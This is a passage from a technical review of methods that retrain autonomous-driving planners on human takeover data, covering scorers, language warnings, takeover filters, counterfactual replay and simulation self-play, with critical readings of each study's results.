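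Ren and colleagues consider many possible targets and train a network to choose among them. Their data come from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. After filtering, they had 11,162 one-minute takeover segments, or about 186 hours. In the raw logs, navigation accounted for 36 per cent of the problems, lane changes for 34 per cent and obstacle avoidance for 22 per cent. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8 per cent.

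The deployed model uses seven cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Ten times a second, it produces 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and selects one. Ren and colleagues update it as follows:

1. For each frame, collect 134 candidate paths. They include the recorded path, five versions of it with the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, the deployed model's 32 plans and three randomly altered copies of each plan.
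2. Train a *scorer*, a network that rates every candidate for the given scene.
3. In the six seconds before a takeover, replace the recorded path with the highest-scoring candidate if its score is more than 0.1 higher. Keep the recorded path everywhere else.
4. Retrain the planning part of the driving model on the resulting targets.

If p(u) is the car's recorded position u seconds from now, a shift of Δ seconds gives the path

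p(u + Δ) − p(Δ)

The subtraction moves the start of the path to the car's current position. In the lorry example, the car is 33 metres from the lorry and travelling at 13.75 m/s 1.5 seconds before the takeover. Shifting the recording by 1.5 seconds gives a path that starts at 10 m/s and stops after 10 metres, 23 metres short of the lorry.

No car could follow that path exactly. Its speed can't drop from 13.75 to 10 m/s in an instant, and stopping from 13.75 m/s within 10 metres would require braking at about 9.5 m/s², which is probably beyond the tyres' grip. Ren and colleagues reject a shifted path only if its initial speed is off by more than 5 m/s or its heading by more than 30 degrees, so this one would pass. They treat the candidates as proposals to be scored, not as physically consistent drives. Shifted steering can also go wrong, because a swerve in this example would happen 18 metres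 further back along the road, where there may be a kerb. In two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths leave the drivable area.

The altered copies provide alternatives by multiplying a plan's forward and sideways distances by random factors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weak braking plan needs 45 metres to stop, so any copy with a forward factor below 0.89 would stop the car before the lorry. About a third of the copies would do this. These paths aren't exactly drivable either, because the factor also changes their initial speed.

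### What the scorer learns

Two losses train the scorer. The first is a cross-entropy loss that treats the candidate closest to the recorded path as the right answer. It teaches the scorer what acceptable driving looks like. It applies to ordinary automated driving and to human driving after a takeover, and also to the six seconds before a takeover, but with a tenth of the weight.

The other loss applies only to those six seconds:

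L = log(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is an average of the alternatives' scores (the logarithm of the mean of their exponentials). The loss is 0.69 when the two are equal and 0.13 when s_rec is 2 points lower than s_alt.

This loss is unpaired, like the labels of Xia and colleagues. It trains the scorer to rate weak braking followed by hard braking as worse than the alternatives in general. The scorer has to infer which alternative is best from what it has learned about acceptable driving elsewhere. The result depends on that inference, since the car would also hit the lorry under some of the alternatives.

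The approach offers some protection against needless takeovers. If the car was driving well and the driver braked for no reason, the recorded path includes the needless braking, so giving it a low score may do no harm. The scorer can still choose the model's original plan, which remains among the candidates.

In the final retraining, Ren and colleagues change only the networks that produce and select plans. Training moves the plan nearest the target closer to it and teaches the selection network to choose that plan. This step, called *distillation*, transfers the scorer's choices to the driving model, so the car doesn't need to run the scorer.

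In a sample of training batches, the procedure replaced 34 per cent of the targets in the six-second window. That window is a tenth of each segment, so only about 3 per cent of all targets would change.

### Results on reconstructed takeovers

Ren and colleagues reconstructed 596 difficult scenes from takeover logs held out of training. The simulator renders new camera and lidar data as the car moves, so the tests are closed-loop. A run succeeds if it passes automated checks, including that the path is valid and that the car doesn't hit road users, obstacles or kerbs. The table shows success rates on the 587 scenes that were valid for every method.

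| Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Reward fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in (245) | 86.9% | 84.9% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic (57) | 61.4% | 79.0% | 73.7% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic (49) | 40.8% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 51.0% |
| Junction (189) | 67.7% | 74.1% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Unprotected left turn (47) | 42.6% | 63.8% | 70.2% | 72.3% |
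| All (587) | 70.87% | 75.30% | 77.34% | 81.60% |

The full method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the deployed model and 37 more than direct imitation of the recorded paths. Cut-ins, which leave little time to react, account for 19 of those 37 scenes. Direct imitation succeeded in five fewer cut-in scenes than the deployed model. This could be because the car learns to react late when it imitates late corrections, but a difference this small could also be chance.

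The large gain on unprotected left turns comes from only 47 scenes, where successes rose from 20 to 34. Direct imitation succeeded in 30 and reward fine-tuning in 33, so this category provides little evidence about which way of using the takeovers is best.

Reward fine-tuning uses the same kind of scorer but trains the planner directly to produce high-scoring paths, whereas the full method trains it to copy a chosen path. Ren and colleagues suggest that reward fine-tuning makes the planner drift towards paths unlike those the scorer was trained on, where its scores are unreliable. The same problem occurs when a policy exploits a critic's errors. Choosing from a fixed set of candidates limits the harm from such errors.

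The approach loses its advantage without the learned scorer. Choosing targets with hand-written rules gave 75.1 per cent, almost the same as direct imitation, and adjusting the recorded paths with a conventional optimiser gave 71.9 per cent.

In one test scene, similar to the lorry example, a pedestrian walks into the car's path. The deployed model brakes at no more than about 2.5 m/s² and hits the pedestrian. The retrained model starts braking earlier, brakes at up to about 3.8 m/s² and slows almost to a halt.

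### Which parts of the method mattered

Ren and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the method changed. The first four variants had 594 valid scenes and the others had 591, a difference that changes the full method's score by a tenth of a point.

| Version | Success | Targets replaced before takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4–81.5% | 34% |
| No altered copies of the model's plans | 73.2% | – |
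| Five altered copies of each plan instead of three | 78.6% | – |
| One shift, of 0.5 seconds | 75.3% | – |
| Three shifts, up to 1.5 seconds | 75.9% | – |
| Scorer trained without takeover preferences | 77.2% | 40% |
| Scorer trained on paired preferences | 76.3% | 29% |
| Replacement wherever a candidate scores higher | 79.4% | 78% |

Extending the shifts from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds added 5.6 percentage points. This may mean that many corrections came more than 1.5 seconds late, but the longer range also gives the scorer two more candidates, which could explain the gain instead. Testing five shifts that all stay within 1.5 seconds would separate the two explanations.

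The paired preference version follows TakeAD in treating the recorded path as good, while the unpaired version treats the same path as bad. The 5-point difference between them therefore reflects opposite judgements of the late correction as well as the use of pairs. It is good evidence against labelling the whole recorded path as desirable, but a pair that preferred an earlier correction to the recorded one might work well.

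The evidence for selective replacement is weaker. When Ren and colleagues removed the six-second limit and the 0.1 margin, the scorer replaced more than twice as many targets, but the model succeeded in only 12 fewer scenes. Limiting replacement still makes sense, because there is no reason to change the target during most automated driving.

Several variants did no better, or only slightly better, than direct imitation, and one did worse, so the method seems sensitive to its settings. Ren and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. If they chose the settings on these same scenes, the final score is somewhat inflated.

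They also tested the scorer by itself on 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers. The path it ranked best was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's over six seconds, compared with 1.75 metres without takeover preferences and 1.91 with paired ones. Because the test used only ordinary driving, it doesn't show that the scorer chooses well just before a takeover, which is the only time its choice affects the training.

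The closed-loop test has other limits. Other traffic follows its recorded path whatever the car does, and the checks that Ren and colleagues name don't cover progress or comfort. A car that misses its exit without hitting anything could therefore pass, even though navigation and lane changes caused nearly 70 per cent of the problems in the raw logs. Ren and colleagues also don't report a road trial of the updated model.

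### A warning in words

A vision-language-action model allows a different kind of label. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao et al.) starts from SimLingo, a model that takes front-camera images, writes a short sentence about what to do, and then plans a path and speed. The paper's method, TakeVLA, corrects the sentence for the moments before a takeover but does not specify the action.

The takeovers come from a rule-based program with full information about the simulated world, not from people. The program takes control for 2.5 seconds in any of three situations:

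- It would slow down behind another vehicle, but the model has failed to respond for half a second.
- It predicts a collision within one second if nothing changes speed or direction.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lane.

During a takeover, the model learns from the program's actions and from a sentence that states the danger. For emergency braking, "Decelerate to stay behind" becomes "Stop now to avoid a collision". The second before the takeover gets the same kind of sentence but no target action. For each training sample, the loss is

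L = L_text + (1 − m) L_action

where m is 1 before a takeover and 0 otherwise. The text loss is the usual cross-entropy, and the action loss measures the distance from the program's path and speed.

This can affect the driving because SimLingo has already learned to match its driving to the sentences it writes, and the training includes exercises to preserve that link. If the model writes "stop now" a second earlier, it should also brake earlier, although nobody has specified how hard it should brake.

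TakeVLA's one-second warning can start too late to label the original mistake. In the lorry example, the collision rule would act 0.8 seconds later than the human driver did, with only 8 metres left. The warning would begin one second before the rule acted, when the car had already been braking too gently for 1.8 seconds.

### How much takeover data to mix in

Each round of TakeVLA collects about 40,000 takeover samples and 10,000 from the second before each takeover. Training draws 20 per cent of its samples from these and the rest from the original 3.1 million frames. Over eight epochs of 500,000 draws each, a takeover sample from the first round appears 16 times on average, and an original frame about once.

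Gao and colleagues tried shares from 10 to 100 per cent. The driving score peaked at 20 per cent, then fell gradually to its lowest at 100 per cent, when they used none of the original data. Sirius did best at 50 per cent, but its robots had much less to forget.

The best share probably also depends on the number of takeovers. With only 500 takeover samples, a 20 per cent share would repeat each one 1,600 times, and the model might memorise them. A car maker should therefore consider the number of repetitions as well as the percentage.

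### Practising in reconstructed scenes

After this supervised training, TakeVLA uses reinforcement learning in simple reconstructions of the takeover scenes, which Gao and colleagues call *Scenario Dreaming*. These reconstructions contain only the positions and shapes of vehicles, with no rendered images. The model generates eight different outputs for a scene, and a program simulates the next two seconds for each, with other traffic replaying its recorded motion. The reward at every simulated step is

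r = −(distance from the program's takeover path) − (30 if the car overlaps another road user)

Training makes outputs with an above-average total reward more likely and those with a below-average reward less likely. The model can therefore learn that one sentence leads to better driving than another, even if neither was in the training data. The training objective also includes a term that keeps the model close to its supervised version.

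However, the simulation covers only two seconds. If it starts when the weak braking starts, it ends two seconds before the car would hit the lorry, so the collision penalty never applies. The distance term might still help, but only if the program's path already includes earlier braking.

Gao and colleagues then tested the model on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The table shows the first-round gains as they added each component, and the result after three complete rounds.

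| Training | Driving score | Routes succeeded | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 84.79 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Takeover data added | 86.22 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| More urgent sentences added | 86.73 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| Sentences before the takeover added | 87.25 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| Reinforcement learning added | 87.79 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |
| Three complete rounds | 89.72 | 73.7% | 8.08 s |

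The takeover data produced almost all of the first-round gain in successful routes. The data from the seconds before the takeover added only 0.3 percentage points, less than one route, but raised the average time to collision by almost half a second. It seems mainly to have made the car keep a larger margin. Later rounds brought further successes, but the time to collision stayed about the same because it had already reached its final gain of 11.8 per cent after the first round.

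The final model doesn't seem to have increased its time to collision just by driving slowly, because its speed relative to other traffic was almost identical to SimLingo's. The average is still a weak measure of safety, because it covers every road user ahead that the car is approaching within 100 metres. A rise from 7 to 8 seconds doesn't show what happened when only one or two seconds remained.

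SimLingo normally relies on a rule that makes it creep forward after standing still for a long time. Without that rule, TakeVLA scored 86.4 and SimLingo 79.2, so training on takeovers from stuck cars appears to have taught TakeVLA when to set off again.

Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in later rounds to the program having information the model lacks. The program can react to road users that the model's front camera doesn't show, and the model can't learn to respond to something it can't see. Human drivers would reduce this problem because they see roughly what the car's cameras see, but they would introduce the delays described above. If a person takes over a second late, the one-second warning may cover only the end of the mistake. TakeVLA's results therefore don't show how well the method would work with takeovers by real drivers.

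### Where the better action comes from

Ren and colleagues assume that a good action is among their candidates and that the scorer can recognise it. Five of those candidates repeat the driver's later motion, which works well if the right response has the same form early and late, but sometimes it doesn't. In the lorry example, the driver stops and then steers round, but a car that reacts early enough could change lane without stopping. Shifting the recording can't produce that lane change, so it can enter the training only if one of the model's own plans, or an altered copy of one, already resembles it.

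TakeVLA assumes that the model can already act correctly once it describes the situation correctly. It therefore doesn't copy the driver's late manoeuvre to a place where it doesn't fit. But it can't teach a skill that the model lacks, and an urgent description may make the car brake too hard while the danger is still far away. It also needs the cause of each takeover, which can be read from the rule the program applied but which human drivers seldom record.

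Zhu and colleagues also leave open what the better action would have been, but they ask the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that the person could no longer prevent. The method treats this rating as the amount of error the person was tolerating. If a supervisor objected to one stretch of driving, and an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor accepted another, the first stretch must have been worse. These comparisons train a *cost function*, and the policy learns to choose low-cost actions while imitating the corrections.

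They tested this with human supervisors in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. On a motorway, the trained car crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. Part of the advantage came from extra unsupervised drives, some of which ended in crashes. Without those drives, the trained car failed in 50 per cent of runs, which is the fairer figure to compare with HG-DAgger's 85 per cent. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (24 against 36 per cent) and smaller still at a junction (40 against 45 per cent).

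When Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the level of delay they had asked the supervisor to aim for, the failure rate on the motorway rose from 34 to 58 per cent. The method also anchors the comparisons by adding random noise to expert actions and assigning each noisy action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Without this anchor, the car failed in 99 per cent of runs.

Few drivers would rate every takeover, but a program could estimate the delay for some of them. For a stationary obstacle like the lorry, it could compare the braking required when the mistake began with the braking required when the driver acted. It could also calculate a suitable braking target directly, without a scorer or a warning in words. Learned targets are more useful when other road users are moving, but it is also harder in those cases to check whether the chosen action would have been better.

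## Which takeovers are worth learning from?

The methods for correcting what the car did in the seconds before a takeover assume that it made a mistake, but often it didn't. A driver may take over to stop for petrol or because a passenger feels sick, or may knock the steering wheel by accident. Even when something did go wrong, the fault may lie outside the planner, the part of the system that chooses the path.

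The table uses variations on the lorry example to show what a learner would pick up if it treated every takeover as a planning mistake.

| Cause | What happened | What the learner would pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | The car detects the lorry but brakes too gently | The right lesson, apart from any delay in the correction |
| Perception error | The car doesn't detect the lorry and keeps its speed | Brake on roads that look empty |
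| Navigation choice | The driver turns off before the lorry to buy petrol | Leave the planned route for no reason |
| Discomfort or distrust | The driver brakes a second before the car would have | Brake earlier than necessary, whoever is in the car |
| No fault | The driver simply feels like driving | Avoid whatever the car happened to be doing |

Takeovers caused by perception errors are especially harmful to train on if the update leaves the perception network unchanged, as in the fleet study by Ren and colleagues. If the missed lorry does not appear in the planner's input, the training data pair an apparently empty road with hard braking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 frames showing an apparently empty road come from such takeovers, and each counts 49 times as much as an ordinary frame. A cloned policy would then brake on an empty road 33 per cent of the time. These takeovers should go to the engineers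 who train the perception network instead of being used to train the planner.

Navigation takeovers need sorting too. When a driver takes over because they changed their mind about the route, the takeover doesn't reveal a fault in the car. But in one case that Ren and colleagues illustrate, the car failed to follow its own route to the right. Discarding all navigation takeovers would discard cases like this one too.

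### Why drivers take over

Research on this question began well before anyone used takeovers to train large driving models. In 2021, Gershon and colleagues described thousands of transfers of control and their contexts. More recently, Wang and Zhou started with 16,446 takeovers and removed unclear cases and those that led into a deliberate turn, lane change or stop at a junction. This left 6,206, or 38 per cent. Many of the cars had assistance systems that can't turn at junctions or stop for red lights, so the remaining share would probably be higher for a system built for city streets.

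*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance. They often took over because they expected the system to fail (138 mentions). They also mentioned trying out new software (35), a passenger's discomfort (28), the pleasure of driving (17), a wrong route (15) and having no reason they could name (8). A program counted these mentions by searching the transcripts for related words close together, so the counts show which reasons exist but are a poor guide to how often each one leads to a takeover.

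*Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports a survey of users of partial automation in which 76 per cent said they switch the system off when they don't trust it, and 68 per cent when driving is fun. A takeover for fun can look much like a response to a mistake, unless the log also shows what the car would have done next.

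Professional test drivers presumably take over for fun less often, but their takeovers need sorting too. Nordhoff cites an analysis of 14,525 disengagements. The leading cause was error in estimating the vehicle's location and trajectory, which retraining the planner would not fix.

### DRARL: looking for an unusual road user

Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, set out to improve a driving policy after a single takeover. They argue that fixing each case by hand burdens engineers and may interfere with other driving functions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, continue this work and add a better way to find the reason for a takeover. They look for it in the behaviour of other road users:

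1. Train a prediction model on the traffic that the policy met during its own training. From the last few frames, the model generates possible positions for each road user one second later.
2. For each road user in the takeover recording, generate 1,000 such positions and fit a probability distribution to them.
3. Compare the distribution with where the road user actually went. If the probability of that position is below 0.01 per cent, the behaviour is *out of distribution*, meaning that the policy has hardly ever met anything like it.
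4. Trace each road user back from the takeover. The reason starts with the first out-of-distribution behaviour and ends at the takeover.
5. If nobody did anything unusual, classify the takeover as casual and discard it.
6. Otherwise, rebuild the scene in a simulator and train the policy there by reinforcement learning.

The last step has to produce many scenes from one recording. A replay provides only one, and its traffic can't react when the policy changes its driving. If driving models controlled the traffic from the start, the unusual behaviour would probably never occur. DRARL therefore switches between two kinds of training episode. In one, the unusual road user follows the recording until the behaviour begins, and then a driving model with random noise takes over. In the other, the road user follows the recording until the behaviour ends. The policy encounters both a cyclist who rushes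 across the junction and one who starts the same way but may yield.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushes across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cuts in sharply, and trained on fewer than 5 per cent of each set. To detect overcautious driving, they also tested milder versions in which the other road user only speeds up slightly or drifts within its lane. The car passes if it neither collides nor gets stuck.

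| Training | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Reason starts at a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

The middle row shows that timing matters. When the start of the reason was chosen at random, the car avoided many collisions with cyclists and pedestrians but got stuck in 39 per cent of the crossing cases, compared with 18 per cent for DRARL's policy. When Zhou and colleagues set the start at the takeover itself, training brought almost no improvement, which fits the evidence that the mistake usually comes earlier.

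The evidence for the filter is weaker. The filter found no reason for a takeover in 92.5 per cent of 2,400 frames from ordinary driving, which were used as examples of casual takeovers although nobody took over in them. It also found no reason in 94.7 per cent of 600 cases where the car had failed to detect rubbish on a simulated road. The second result is partly by design, since DRARL checks only the objects that appear in the recording. A filter that never found a reason would score 100 per cent on both tests. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the filter recognises takeovers that the policy did cause.

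DRARL would probably discard the lorry takeover because the lorry stays still, as the prediction model forecasts, and the only mistake is the car's own braking. The filter can identify one useful kind of takeover, but a car maker shouldn't delete everything the filter rejects. Considering only road users within 20 metres raised the first figure to 99.7 per cent. That limit may suit slow junctions, but a car at 15 m/s covers 20 metres in 1.3 seconds, so the limit would exclude many hazards on faster roads.

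### DTCCL: letting the planner drive the scene again

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct filter for autonomous buses. It rebuilds every takeover in a simulator and lets the planner drive without human help. It keeps only the 756 scenes in which the planner consistently fails. This filter should keep the lorry takeover, because the car would hit the lorry. It can also find faults that involve no unusual road user. In one case, the planner drove towards a junction although the perception system had correctly detected a red light.

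Like the simulated check on pairs of actions described earlier, this filter is only as reliable as its predictions of other traffic. It also discards intermittent faults because it requires consistent failure, yet a planner that fails in one of ten replays is still dangerous on a bus route it drives every day.

Yang and colleagues then create variants of each remaining scene. Positive variants make small, safe changes to the bus's position or speed, or remove road users that don't affect it. Negative variants add a slow vehicle ahead, for example, or push the bus towards a collision. The planner imitates the human corrections in the original and positive scenes, while another loss term keeps it close to its previous version. It also trains on a *contrastive loss*, which shapes how the network represents the scenes internally:

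L = −log[ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the representations of the original scene and a positive variant, s₋ is the similarity to a negative variant, and τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. The loss falls as the network represents the original as more similar to the positive (safe) variant than to the negative (unsafe) one. Some negative variants are questionable. For example, removing the vehicle ahead counts as negative, but it usually makes a scene safer.

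The tests used more than 2,500 scenes from past takeovers. Higher is better in every column, including time to collision, which appears here as a score.

| Training | Overall | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeover data | 44.56 | 42.87 | 41.08 | 61.28 |
| Imitation of the corrections | 51.53 | 60.04 | 44.50 | 60.88 |
| Imitation with positive variants | 51.23 | 60.72 | 37.74 | 61.00 |
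| DTCCL | 69.66 | 85.67 | 75.42 | 58.70 |

Yang and colleagues report an improvement of 48.6 per cent, but the baseline is unclear. They give it as direct retraining in the abstract and as the original planner in the main text. Neither fits the scores in their table, which give an improvement of 35 per cent over direct retraining and 56 per cent over the original planner.

The 18-point gain over direct imitation is still large. It appeared only with the contrastive loss and its negative variants, and positive variants alone didn't help. But Yang and colleagues don't say whether the test scenes included the 756 used for training. If so, part of the gain could come from memorising them.

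### Would the car have coped?

Replaying a takeover without the human is a *counterfactual* test, because it estimates what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, do this offline with learned models instead of a simulator. They call their algorithm iDDQN, and the test works as follows:

1. Start from the recorded camera image at the intervention and apply the action that the agent had proposed.
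2. Predict the next image and reward with one network, and the chance of a crash with another.
3. Let the agent choose its next action from the predicted image, and continue for four steps. A predicted crash ends the run with a penalty.
4. Compare the total reward with what the human earned.

The test favoured the human in 94.2 per cent of cases. However, people intervened on a fixed schedule, once every 20,000 training steps, rather than when they saw a problem. The result suggests that people steered better than an agent that was still learning, but it doesn't show whether the test can separate necessary takeovers from needless ones.

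The predictions may also be too inaccurate for close cases. In Sygkounas and colleagues' example, the human earned 2.22 and the agent would have earned an estimated 2.04, a difference of 0.18 over four steps. The reward predictions were wrong by 0.06 per step on average, and by 0.12 in an unfamiliar environment, so errors in the same direction could account for the whole difference. The crash predictor's accuracy fell from 93 to 83 per cent in the unfamiliar environment.

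A higher reward doesn't mean a takeover was necessary either. The reward in this experiment favoured smooth steering near the centre of the road, so a human could score higher than the agent just by driving more neatly. The test should be whether the car would otherwise have crashed or broken a safety limit. Four steps are also too few to tell, since they cover only 0.4 seconds at ten decisions a second.

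Wang and Zhou's data suggest a simpler test for cars approaching a vehicle ahead. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which a driver had just taken over. For the automated driving before takeovers, they then used the model to simulate one second of human braking from the same starting point. Takeovers were more likely when the car allowed more *looming* (the closing speed divided by the gap) than the simulated human did.

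In the lorry example, looming reaches 0.67 per second at the takeover. If the car had braked at 3.7 m/s² for the previous second, looming would have reached only 0.57. The difference suggests a braking problem, though it doesn't prove that the driver had to take over. Without such a difference, the driver probably took over for another reason.

### Asking for help

These filters sort takeovers after they happen. A system can also request human help itself, which could direct people's limited attention to the most useful cases. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method by Hoque and colleagues, requests help based on how new and how risky a situation is, within a limit on interventions.

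Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, adjust the tolerated risk to how familiar the situation is. Several networks predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. The system hands over to an expert, which may be a person or another program, when

βc + (1 − β)σ > h_max − ρ(h_max − h_min)

On the left, c is the predicted chance of a violation, σ is the predicted uncertainty and β balances the two. On the right, ρ rises from 0 to 1 as the networks' recent predictions get worse, which lowers the threshold from h_max to h_min. Suppose c = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, and the threshold can range from 0.1 to 0.4. The left side is then 0.25. In a familiar situation with ρ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.34, so the car keeps control, but in an unfamiliar one with ρ = 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.16 and the car hands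 over control.

The uncertainty term averages the uncertainty that each network predicts but ignores disagreement between the networks. A busy pedestrian crossing could therefore score high even if the policy has been trained on thousands of them, while a situation where the networks make confident but conflicting predictions could score low.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, train a network to predict when a person would take over. Their method, HiL-OBC, starts with a rule that requests a takeover in the CARLA simulator when the car gets too close to something, strays from its path or ends up in an unexpected state. The network learns from the corrections, and the car then carries out a mixture of two actions:

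a = P a_human + (1 − P) a_base

P is the predicted probability of a takeover, a_human is the network's imitation of the human's action, and a_base is the original policy's action. Mixing the two actions can be dangerous even when both are good. If one passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, an equal mixture steers the car into it.

On long routes, HiL-OBC raised the driving score of LMDrive, a driving policy that uses a large language model, from 27.0 to 35.6. Shi and colleagues report fewer traffic violations, but on these routes LMDrive's violation score (higher is better) fell from 0.724 to 0.650. The violation score also fell for the other two policies they tested, though it rose for all three on shorter routes.

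Two other results from Shi and colleagues are discouraging for offline learning from sparse corrections. With at most 1,500 frames of human intervention, the driving score was 26.5, slightly lower than with none. They suggest that the network had too few examples to predict takeovers reliably. When they trained on a fixed dataset without collecting further corrections, the score fell to 12.7, less than half the original model's score.

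*UniIntervene++* (2026) replaces most human help with help from other programs. During training, a robot arm can follow its learned policy, return to a path from a successful demonstration, or use a program that combines standard movements. A scheduler learns which option works best in each situation, with a small penalty for using help. Across five tasks, the trained policies succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for HIL-SERL. People controlled 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54 per cent for HIL-SERL.

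People or programs still controlled 56 per cent of the steps. Without the program of standard movements, success fell to zero on both tasks in that test. A car maker could use an emergency braking system or a cautious backup planner in a similar way, but a backup that handled every difficult case well would leave little need for human corrections.

A car that signals for help must also do so early enough for the driver to respond, and the driver must keep watching in case it fails to signal. Offline learning avoids both problems. A car maker could use the same risk and novelty scores to rank recordings and have people review the highest-ranked ones after the drive, when a delay of a few seconds does no harm.

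### The errors nobody noticed

A takeover penalty does little about errors that drivers seldom notice, such as following too closely. Ren and colleagues treat automated driving without a takeover as acceptable, which is reasonable for most of it but also puts these unnoticed errors among the examples of good driving. If drivers take over in only 10 of 100 cases of close following, the learner treats the other 90 as good driving.

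Drivers also affect which situations get into the log. Nordhoff's interviewees switched the automation off in bad weather or on unusual roads because they didn't expect it to cope. This may well be sensible, but it leaves the log with no evidence of how the policy would have driven in those conditions. Filtering narrows the selection further. DRARL drops faults that don't involve an unusual road user, and replay drops faults that the simulator can't reproduce. A system that asks for help can fail to ask when it is wrong but highly confident.

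If a car maker knew how often drivers notice each kind of error, it could weight each takeover by the inverse of that rate. With the earlier rates of 10 per cent for close following and 90 per cent for late braking, a takeover for close following would get a weight of 10 and one for late braking a weight of about 1.1. In practice, these rates are unknown, and weighting cannot account for errors that drivers never notice.

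Reviewing a random sample of drives without takeovers would help, but it takes a lot of work. If reviewers find no errors in 300 one-minute clips, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such clips contain an error. That still allows about 0.6 errors an hour, not much below the takeover rate in the once-an-hour example. Showing that unnoticed errors occur less than once in ten hours would take about 1,800 clips with no errors found, and reviewers can miss errors too.

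An automatic check for errors, such as short following distances, could also help estimate how many errors drivers miss. Suppose drivers object to 60 errors, the check finds 80, and 40 are in both sets. The check has found two thirds of the errors that drivers noticed. If it finds the same share of all errors, there are 80 ÷ ⅔ = 120 in total, including 20 that neither the drivers nor the check found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if the errors that are obvious to drivers are also the easiest for the check to find, which seems likely.

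## Are takeovers needed if a car can practise in simulation?

Learning from takeovers depends on a driver noticing a mistake and acting on it. A simulator detects a collision whether or not anyone is paying attention, and a simulated car can hit the lorry a thousand times while it learns when to brake. If this practice makes a car drive better than people do, there may be little reason to collect their corrections. The strongest case for this view rests on two results from late 2026.

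### DriveZero: practice in recorded scenes

Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) splits the problem between a teacher and a student. The teacher, DriveRL, is a small network that never sees a camera image. Its input is the exact positions of nearby road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights. It starts with random weights and learns as follows:

1. Place the car in one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes, and choose one or two goal points based on where the human driver went next.
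2. Let the car drive for up to 22 seconds. In half of the simulated worlds, other traffic replays its recorded motion. In the other half, most vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance.
3. Compute the reward for every step.
4. Update the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a critic expected.

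Xiaomi's engineers ran almost 200,000 of these worlds at once. In 21 hours of training, that adds up to roughly 330 years of driving. The reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) ( g + (1/110) Π q )

Here h is −1 for a collision and around −2 for leaving the road, and d is 1 if either has just ended the drive. The bonus g is 0.5, given once, when the car comes within 1.5 metres of a goal. The six scores q, each between 0 and 1, cover crossing lanes, staying near the centreline, keeping off the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The reward multiplies them, so a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. The reward includes no comparison with what the human driver did.

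The student drives from camera images. For each recorded moment, the teacher drives on for four seconds using the exact positions, and the student learns to produce the same path from the images. The teacher could also drive routes that the human didn't take. On the NAVSIM benchmark, a student trained on human paths scored 93.9, and one trained on the teacher's paths for the same routes scored 93.6. Adding other routes raised the score to 94.4. The teacher's paths were therefore no better to learn from than the human's, but they could cover situations that were never recorded.

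### OpenGigaflow: practice without recordings

In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues (2026) use no recorded drives. Their cars learn in the synthetic towns of the CARLA simulator by *self-play*, where the other cars are copies of the policy being trained. The copies constantly get in each other's way, which creates conflicts that nobody had to record or script. The method follows *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), in which a single policy trained without human data beat specialised planners on three benchmarks. Because there is no human driving to imitate, the developers have to write the rules that determine the reward.

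After a trillion steps of experience, the cars drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions, meaning a collision or leaving the road. Charraut and colleagues point out that this was on the training maps and among copies of the same policy, so they also tested the policy on nuPlan without further training.

The table compares both systems with earlier approaches, again with the score in replayed traffic first and in reactive traffic second.

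| Driver | Val14 | Test14-Hard | Test14-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's drive | 93.5 / 80.3 | 86.0 / 68.8 | 94.0 / 75.9 |
| Offline RL with the interaction penalty (Selim and colleagues) | 91.3 / 84.3 | 78.3 / 72.9 | 93.3 / 86.3 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM-Closed) | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 | 90.1 / 91.6 |
| DriveRL | 95.2 / 94.3 | 90.0 / 89.2 | 94.5 / 95.0 |
| OpenGigaflow | 87.5 / 91.8 | – | – |

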